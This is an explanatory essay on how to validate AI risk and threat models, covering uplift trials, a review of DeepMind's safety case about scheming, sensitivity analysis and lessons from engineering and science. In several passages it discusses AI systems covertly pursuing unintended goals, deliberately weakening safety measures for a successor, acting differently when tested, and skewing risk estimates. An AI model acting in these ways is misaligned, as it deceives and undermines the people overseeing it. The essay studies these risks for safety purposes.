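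Suppose a model implies that 20 out of 100 beginners can complete a step without AI and 50 can with it, and the modellers commit to a range of 40 to 60 for the second figure. If only 25 succeed with AI in the trial, the model has overestimated the benefit of AI for that step. The modellers might still object that the trial was unlike a real attack, but they could have raised this beforehand. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always obvious how to turn a risk model's output into a prediction for a trial.

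Checking individual steps can also reveal errors that cancel out in the total. If a model uses twice the true success rate of attacks and half the true number of attackers, its estimate of annual damage will still be correct. But it will exaggerate how much AI helps each attacker and understate how many people AI draws into attacking, so a government relying on it could spend money on the wrong safeguards.

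Murray and colleagues also want to compare their forecasts with threat intelligence, the information that security companies collect about real attacks. One of their models predicts that double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, will rise substantially once AI systems can do all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

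This bold prediction is a good test, but the result would be hard to interpret. Attackers and defenders also change while AI systems improve, so a rise in attacks could have another cause. If there were no rise, the model might have overestimated how much AI helps attackers, or defences might have improved, which SaferAI's models assume won't happen. Murray and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the best open and closed AI systems at each point in time, so that analysts can at least see which ones attackers could have used. Better incident reports would also help. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources.

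### Another team looks for the pathways

An uplift trial can test only the steps included in the threat model, so checking the model's coverage requires looking for missing pathways. Barrett and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend.

The company argued that a misaligned AI system could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness. The tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities. If each ability is necessary, failing either test is enough to show that the system is safe. But if a system could cause severe harm without one of them, the result of that test shows much less.

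The six members of the review team each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They modelled the system as a company would use it, with eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model itself. The software around a language model can supply some of what it lacks. For instance, stored notes from earlier tasks can give it a lot of information about where it is and what it is doing.

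Barrett and colleagues described two classes of pathway:

- In **precursor pathways**, an AI system already in use weakens the company's safety measures, and a more capable successor later takes advantage of this. The first system might do so on purpose. Or staff might hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own safety systems, which could happen even if the AI were perfectly well-intentioned.
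- In **harm-materialisation pathways**, an AI system causes severe harm directly, either by acting on its own or because human error has left it operating in unsafe conditions.

They judged that deliberate weakening of safety measures had low to moderate but rising plausibility, and that over-reliance on AI was highly plausible unless the company had strong oversight. Tests of stealth would not detect over-reliance, which resembles what happened at Buncefield, where supervisors came to depend on the alarms.

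The team also looked for cases in which people under ordinary supervision had caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both accidents resulted from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary checks, without any concealment.

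CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, and the team had defined severe harm as losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Still, a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an ability is necessary. DeepMind could reply that its argument was about scheming and these were accidents. The text of its safety case often limits the argument to scheming, but the main claim in its diagram covers severe harm of any kind, and Barrett and colleagues understood that the company had meant it that broadly. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

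Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out their own pathways before looking at the developer's. They did not fully follow this advice, because everyone on the team had read the safety case before the search began. They knew which assumption they wanted to refute, which helps in finding counterexamples but may have drawn their attention away from other gaps.

If the two lists were independent, their overlap could be used to estimate how many pathways both teams had missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose a developer lists 10 pathways, a review team lists 12, and 6 are on both lists. The developer has found half of the review team's pathways, so its 10 are perhaps half of all pathways, which would make the total 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about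 4 unknown. The number unknown is probably higher, because a pathway that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other.

Reviewers can also search for possible harms more systematically than by brainstorming. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that uses a list of aspects of AI systems, such as capabilities, areas of knowledge and kinds of access. Analysts ask how each aspect could lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that would allow them. This makes analysts less likely to overlook a whole category of harm, though the results still depend on what the list's writers included.

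### When should a threat model expire?

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, within four months. Barrett and colleagues thought the company should have tied this period to something measurable. They also pointed out that the argument relies on AI systems lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working hard to produce. Situational awareness, for example, lets an AI system do more work without supervision, which makes it more useful.

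Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind every number in a risk model, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. The assumptions might be about how often people attempt an attack, how much skill each step takes, or how well defences work. Someone then monitors threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems for signs that the assumptions no longer hold. This is much like Leveson's approach to assumptions in engineering.

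The workshop did not agree on how often to update a model, but most participants thought that events should trigger a revision, and that a fixed timetable was not enough. Possible triggers are:

- the release of a much more capable AI system
- a report of a new kind of attack
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- evidence that a central assumption is false.

Triggers only work if someone can observe them. AI companies hold the usage logs, so an outside body that maintained a risk model would depend on the companies to share their findings. Participants also worried that the people who build risk models and evaluations have too few resources to keep up.

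After a failure, a developer can test an assumption by repeating the situation with one detail changed. Suppose that an AI system deletes a customer's files during a trial run, and the developer assumes that it mistook them for test data. The developer could repeat the task with copies of the files and tell the system that they are real. If it deletes them just as often, the assumption is probably wrong, although the system may not have believed what it was told. Such a test would provide evidence of difference-making, which threat models usually lack.

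### Checks that need no new data

Sensitivity analysis is the easiest way to examine a risk model. Analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result moves. In the four-step example of an attack, the steps had chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to an overall chance of 0.03. If experts think the second step's chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the overall chance ranges from 0.015 to 0.06. If they think the third step's is between 0.5 and 0.7, the overall chance ranges only from 0.025 to 0.035. The next uplift trial should therefore test the second step.

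Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If they do, the model is at least coherent. But changing one input at a time misses what happens when several change together, as AI capabilities tend to do. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume the inputs are independent. Sensitivity analysis also can't show whether a model leaves out a step, because an analyst can only vary the steps it includes.

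Several models can be combined into one estimate. Weather forecasters do this with a weighted average:

combined probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …,

where each p is one model's probability and the weights add up to 1. If two models give a disaster a probability of 0.02 and 0.2, equal weights produce 0.11, while a weight of 0.9 on the first produces 0.038. Jackson and colleagues see this as a promising approach for AI. Weather forecasters, however, can give more weight to the models that have done best in the past. Models of AI catastrophes have no record of success or failure, so somebody has to choose the weights, and in this example the choice changes the answer almost threefold. Showing the two estimates side by side would be more honest.

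Most of the numbers in AI risk models come from experts, and researchers can test whether those experts are paying attention. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after replacing three of them and the reasoning behind them with false versions. The expert objected to all three. More projects could copy this test, but it involved only one person, and it shows that he noticed figures that conflicted with his own views, which could also be mistaken.

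Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to make good estimates without initial data. They see the heavy use of expert judgement as partly compensating for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need. Some workshop participants suggested asking people with good general forecasting records, but it is unclear whether these forecasters could judge how much an AI system would help with one technical step of a cyberattack.

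### Asking AI about the risks of AI

SaferAI used an AI system to produce most of its estimates because few experts understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues report several checks on this estimator. It could predict from descriptions of hacking puzzles which ones had taken people longer to solve. Its estimates of risk rose with the difficulty of the tasks an attacker's AI could do, and changed in sensible directions when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger. Estimates based on two different hacking benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

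Only the check on solving times compares the estimator with something that really happened, and the puzzles may have been in its training data. The other checks show that the estimator is consistent, but a consistent estimator can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads 10°C too high.

SaferAI also compared the estimator with two groups of human experts. The estimator's results closely matched one group's, but the two groups disagreed, so the comparison can't show which group, if either, was right.

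The method is also circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the ones whose risks it estimates, and they may share blind spots. For example, if their training data contain little about a certain kind of attack, the attacker's AI may do badly at it and the estimator may overlook it. That would do little harm by itself. The greater danger is that the estimator judges AI by what people wrote about older, weaker systems, and so underestimates new ones.

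Jackson and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a very capable system could recognise that it is helping to assess AI risk and give answers that serve some other purpose. Using a system from a different developer would reduce this danger but not remove it, since developers train their systems on much of the same text.

The circularity can also be less obvious. Uuk and colleagues used AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the studies they were assessing, including studies of deception by AI. The AI systems gave no marks, and the three raters worked independently of one another. But the raters had no strict rule against seeing the AI's comments before they finished marking, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same comments.

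AI estimators may still be worth using despite these problems, especially where the alternative is no estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining them with human experts and testing them more thoroughly. They mention ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasts but does not yet cover the technical questions that AI risk models depend on. Researchers could add cyberattack questions that will be resolved within a few months, so that neither the AI systems nor the human experts could have seen the answers in advance.

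## Does a causal justification solve the validation problem or only move it?

Every causal justification has a problem like the circularity of using AI to estimate the risks of AI. An engineer who can't show that failed valves predict explosions can turn to a model of how explosions happen, but then needs a reason to trust the model. The obvious test is to compare the model's predictions with real explosions, but there are too few of them. With enough explosions, the engineer could test the valve indicator directly and wouldn't need the model.

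A sceptic can therefore argue that the causal model only moves the validation problem, because the model now needs the evidence that the indicator lacked. The same difficulty has arisen in several other fields, and experience there strengthens this argument.

### How do you check the first thermometer?

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls one version of the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, explains the problem. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they can't observe directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law, X = f(Y), that gives X for every value of Y. To test the law, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but they need the law to find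 X.

Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would have a temperature halfway between them. Mercury came closest to the halfway mark. But the mixture is halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, and it could not be established without an accurate thermometer.

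For a risk indicator, X is the risk of an explosion, Y is the share of valves that fail a test, and the law connecting them comes from the risk model. The engineer can't sense X directly, even as roughly as De Luc could feel the temperature of water with his hand.

### From rats to people

Risk models often rely on evidence from cases that are smaller or safer than the one that matters. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel about when this is reasonable. For example, researchers give a suspected poison to rats because they can't give it to people. To apply the result to people, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the ways that affect the outcome. But if they knew that much about people, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

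Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that two populations can differ at three levels. A factor that strengthens the effect may be more common in one population, the same factor may have a different influence in each, or the cause may not be connected to the effect at all in one of them. Adjusting for the first kind of difference helps only if the other two are absent. An engineer who uses small gas leaks to learn about large ones can adjust for the amount of gas, but it is harder to know whether a large leak does something that small ones never do, such as reaching a flame on another deck.

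### More than one model fits

Even a model that agrees with all the available data could be wrong. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and different models can give the same results. A correct prediction only partly confirms a model, and concluding from it that the model is true would be a fallacy, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

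In the petrol tank example, the original model has 0.1 threats a year and an automatic trip that fails one time in a hundred. A rival model with 0.01 threats a year and a trip that fails one time in ten predicts the same number of overflows. No record of overflows, however long, could distinguish the two models, but they support different decisions. If the trip's failure rate rises by four percentage points, the first model predicts five times as many overflows and the second only 1.4 times as many.

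Oreskes and colleagues were writing about nature, but a tank is an open system too, because its engineering drawings leave out the weather, the pipeline's customers and the supervisors' habits. In this example, the site could find out which model was right by testing the trip, which suggests that the sceptic's case has limits.

### Firing chickens at jet engines

Testing the parts of a model separately raises the question of how closely each test resembles real use, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) illustrates it with a test that new jet engines must pass before the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. Engineers run the engine at maximum climbing speed and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a compressed-air cannon. They also fire a volley of eight medium-sized birds and another of sixteen small ones.

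Nearly every detail of the FAA's bird test involves a judgement about what matters. The FAA specifies the weight of the birds but not the species, so chickens stand in for ducks and gulls, although a denser bird of the same weight may do more damage. The birds travel at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics would prefer 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier to pass, which the pilots' association calls an unproven assumption. The test does not include a volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks and an aircraft at Dallas once left 430 dead starlings on the runway.

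Aircraft often swallow birds without trouble, so the bird-strike test can't be a bad one. Validation is a more serious problem when a regulator needs to know that failures are extremely rare. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that critical parts of an airliner commonly have to average a billion hours between failures. To demonstrate this directly, engineers would have to run a part for 114,000 years without a failure. They instead test less reliable components and multiply the failure rates, which is correct only if the components fail independently. But testing how often they fail together would take about as long as testing the part directly.

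### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

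The vertical bar means "given that". Let the argument have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and let the chance of catastrophe be 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. More precise data for the report's calculation would make almost no difference.

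The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

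Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion. How often that happens is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the number should be.

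Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to think of any argument that people could trust that much.

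### What is gained by moving the problem

A defender of causal models can accept all this and still think the engineer has made progress. Nobody could test the single claim that failed valves predict explosions. The model divides it into smaller claims about how often gas leaks, how often valves stick, how much gas a stuck valve lets through, and how often the resulting cloud ignites. Engineers can test these by counting leaks, closing valves, and igniting gas at a test site.

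Separate tests also help people find mistakes. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation, only a group of them. If a model of explosions made a wrong prediction, the engineer wouldn't know which part was wrong. Testing the valves separately narrows this down, and the engineer can replace a bad figure for valve failures without discarding the rest of the model.

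Adding an independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of being wrong much more than improving the first argument does. If a second argument also puts the catastrophe at one in a billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, both fail together one time in a million. The total probability of catastrophe then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But two arguments can share a flaw if they rely on the same assumption, as the two barriers on the petrol tank relied on one gauge. If the chance of a shared flaw is 1 in 10,000, the total is about one in ten million.

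The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider used this approach for black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would be unable to lose its electric charge, and we would already know from similar black holes made in natural collisions whether they were dangerous. If that was also wrong, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or be a kind that would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago, and astronomers can still see those stars. Ord and colleagues thought having several arguments made the case for safety considerably stronger, though they did not think the report should settle the question.

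### Better thermometers, better theories

Chang answers his own problem with the work of Henri Victor Regnault, and this answer is the most encouraging part of the defender's case. In 1847 Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass did not agree. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one read 354 and another read 360.5. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees even when they contained air at different densities, so Regnault used those.

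The European benchmark exercises in effect applied Regnault's test to quantitative risk assessment, which failed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, instruments can pass because they share a bias. Still, Regnault's test eliminated a bad candidate without requiring scientists to know the true temperature.

Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for the longer process by which people moved from the sense of touch to thermometers to a theory of heat. They then used the theory to correct the thermometers that had helped them develop it. No one had a foundation free of assumptions at any point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the process looks unjustified only to someone who insists on such a foundation.

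Iteration depends, however, on getting results often enough to correct the theory, and Regnault could heat his thermometers as often as he liked. Downer compares two industries with similar models but very different amounts of experience. Airliners turn out to be about as reliable as their designers predict, even though Downer doubts the calculations behind those predictions. He explains that the industry doesn't really depend on the calculations, because engineers learn from the many nearly identical aircraft in service and keep new designs close to the old ones. Downer argues that nuclear engineers can't do the same, because there are too few reactors and they vary too much.

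Steel's answer to the extrapolator's circle has a similar limit. He recommends comparing only the stages where the two populations are most likely to differ, preferably late ones that every effect has to pass through. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To find out which animal was the better model for humans, researchers compared how all three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better model, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole process in a living person.

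Khosrowi points out that people had already eaten aflatoxins and had more liver cancer. The question was whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer, since many of these people also had hepatitis B. He doubts that Steel's method helps much when neither the cause nor the effect has happened yet, at least with the statistical data that economists prefer, and suggests adding qualitative evidence. Validating an indicator of an unprecedented catastrophe is this harder kind of case. Steel's advice about where to look is still good, because checking the stage most likely to differ is better than checking one that is bound to be the same.

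### Which of the four claims can people test?

Moving the validation problem helps most with the measurement claim, because measurement claims are about something that exists now, and there is usually a second way to examine it. Scientists can check a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which works on a different principle, before using it to test whether things expand when they get hot. Without that check, the test would seem circular, because the mercury thermometer itself relies on expansion. The staff at Buncefield could likewise have checked the high-level switch without using the test lever, by carefully raising the liquid in the tank until the switch responded.

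People can test the connection claim in pieces, and the early pieces are normally the easiest. Leaks and stuck valves are common enough to count. Ignition and escape are not, so engineers rely on experiments, which raise the same doubts as the chickens, since a gas cloud over an empty field may behave differently from one on a crowded platform. Engineers also have to test how the pieces fit together, especially whether the failures are independent, and this takes far more data than testing each piece. The connection claim is therefore partly testable, but the evidence is weakest for the steps closest to the catastrophe.

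The stability claim is about the future, so no test can settle it in advance. Acting on a model can also make the model out of date. Trott repeats Steel's example of an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Both rich and poor villagers benefited at first, but the landowners now had to harvest quickly and found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire their neighbours. They therefore no longer needed the feasts and bonuses that had helped them secure labour. An accurate account of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to it afterwards. People can test stability only by continuing to check, as Leveson recommends, and each check covers only the period up to the present.

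### Is coverage what remains?

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device, Castle Bravo, on a Pacific atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced 15 million. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, out of their model. Measuring the reactions in the model more carefully would not have revealed the missing one.

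Lord Kelvin made a less dangerous mistake of the same kind when he estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew then about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. Castle Bravo's designers could perhaps have thought of lithium-7, but the best physicists of Kelvin's day would probably have missed the problem if they had reviewed his work. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, argues that some technological accidents are like this too. He uses the 1988 fuselage failure on an Aloha Airlines flight to challenge the idea that every failure results from an error somebody could in principle have foreseen.

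Tests of components can't establish coverage, because people can test only the components they have thought of. Coverage is therefore the part of the original problem that remains when everything else has been tested. A record of outcomes provides some evidence about it, because the record counts accidents from every pathway, known or unknown. Norway's offshore record, for example, limits how high the rate of major accidents could be. Although this limit is much too loose to show that a platform is safe, calculating it doesn't require a list of pathways.

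The physicists had a far stricter limit of this kind. Cosmic rays have been colliding with the Moon throughout its history, many with much more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. This is evidence against dangers that nobody has imagined as well as those on the physicists' list. However, it works only if natural collisions resemble those in a collider. They differ in one respect, because anything a cosmic ray produces moves away at high speed, while a collider can produce something slow enough to stay and do damage. The physicists needed further arguments about stars to address this. They relied less on having a complete list of pathways, but more on judging whether natural collisions were similar enough to count as evidence.

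Engineers can also depend less on a complete list of causes by placing a barrier close to the harm. Such a barrier, like the implanted defibrillator, works whatever the original cause. They still have to check the ways the barrier itself could cause harm, but there are far fewer of these.

### Where the problem goes in AI evaluations

When a developer uses a capability test as evidence about catastrophic risk, experts have to translate the test scores into chances of harm, so part of the validation problem becomes checking the experts' judgement. Forecasting questions that resolve within a few months can show whether an expert is good at short-term forecasts about cyberattacks, but they provide much less evidence about how well the expert can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

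Another part of the validation problem moves to the inference from test results to real-world use. Evaluators have to decide which features of a real attack a test must reproduce, such as the time and help available to the attacker, much as the FAA decides which features of a bird matter in bird-strike tests. Developers also change their systems quickly. Airliner designers can rely on long experience with similar aircraft, but a new AI system may have capabilities that no earlier one had, which makes past experience less relevant.

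The rest of the validation problem moves into assumptions about how people and AI systems will adapt. Unlike geese, which don't adapt to a certification test, attackers look for the step that a company has failed to protect, and defenders respond to them. An AI system could also behave differently when it recognises a test. These reactions threaten the stability claim. They also threaten coverage, because an attacker who can't use one pathway has a reason to invent another.

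Jackson and colleagues think coverage is a greater problem for AI than for other dangerous technologies. They say analysts in the nuclear and aerospace industries can clearly specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but that this is impossible for general-purpose systems in open-ended environments. Downer's cases suggest that engineers in those industries are less successful at this than Jackson and colleagues imply. AI is still harder to cover, because a pump has few functions, while those of a general-purpose AI system can't be listed. AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because no natural process has already tested it.

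### A warning needs less trust than an all-clear

A developer can use a system's failure on a capability test to argue that it is safe, or its success to argue that it needs more safeguards. The argument for safety depends much more on the threat model, because it could be wrong if the model omits a pathway to harm. An omitted pathway would only add to the risk, so it doesn't undermine the argument for more safeguards.

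Ord and colleagues' formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a company concludes that releasing a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the company's argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005,

or one in 2,000, about fifty times the company's figure. Now suppose that another model gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and is just as likely to be flawed, with the same 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total only falls to about 9.6 per cent, and the company should respond in the same way.

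*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They come from experts' qualitative assessments, which could be badly wrong in either direction, so the formula gives no general reason to raise them. The formula applies mainly to companies that say the risk from their own systems is very low.

Research on extrapolation supports the same conclusion. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that one relevant difference between two populations is enough to block an inference from one to the other. To justify the inference, researchers would have to know most of the places where the populations might differ, and they rarely do. Even then, an unknown mechanism could offset the effect. For example, extra exercise makes soldiers lose weight when the army controls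 what they eat, but people who choose their own meals may get hungrier and eat more.

A developer who cites a system's failure on a test as evidence of safety has to show that the test conditions match real use in every way that matters. A critic needs to find only one important difference, such as a memory tool that the tested version lacked. The developer then has to repeat the test under the new conditions before relying on it again, though the difference alone doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

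The more disruptive a precaution is, the more of the causal pathway the evidence has to cover. A passed test may be enough reason to monitor a system more closely or run a more realistic trial, because a mistake would do relatively little harm. Withholding a useful medical system for years does much more harm, so a company or government considering it should want evidence that attackers could complete the other steps too.

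### Choosing a safeguard or certifying a system

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate models only in relative terms, and that models are mainly useful as an aid to thinking. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a system is safe, but much less of a problem for someone who has to choose between two safeguards.

The attack in the earlier example has four steps, whose chances of success are 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. One safeguard would halve the chance of success at the second step, and another would reduce the chance at the third step by a third. The overall chance falls from 0.03 to 0.015 with the first safeguard and to 0.02 with the second. The first safeguard is better even if the estimates for all four steps are wrong, as long as the halving and the reduction by a third are right, and it is better however many people attempt the attack.

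The comparison is less reliable when the safeguards protect different pathways. Suppose a third safeguard would cut the risk from another pathway by a quarter. If that pathway has a 0.05 chance of success, the safeguard reduces the risk by 0.0125, less than the 0.015 from the best safeguard on the first pathway. If the true chance is 0.1, the reduction is 0.025 and the third safeguard is better. To choose between pathways, a company therefore needs roughly accurate estimates of how likely each one is to succeed, and the benchmark teams at the ammonia plant often failed to produce such estimates.

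Certification requires the most complete causal model, because a missing route to harm can make an unacceptable risk look acceptable. If the highest acceptable chance of a successful attack is 0.05, a company that knows only about the four-step attack will accept its 0.03 chance of success. But a second route with a 0.05 chance raises the true total to about 0.08. The company can therefore reach the wrong decision even if every figure in its model is right. Its choice between the first two safeguards would still have been correct for the route it knew about. The best safeguard might protect the missing route, but choosing the better of two known ones usually still reduces the risk, unless it opens a new pathway to harm, as the heart drugs in the CAST trial did.

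Rae and colleagues separate three claims about quantitative risk assessment. The strongest is that the total risk figure is accurate enough to lead to correct decisions, for instance when someone compares it with a target. A weaker claim is that the analysis improves safety measurably more than a similar analysis without numbers, and the weakest is that it does some good. They list choosing between designs under the first and second claims, which fits the example of the safeguards. A rough model makes it easy to compare two versions of the same valve, but not two platforms with different kinds of accident.

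A company may first use a capability test to choose safeguards and later cite the same test as proof that a release is safe. The company then needs evidence of coverage that it didn't need before.
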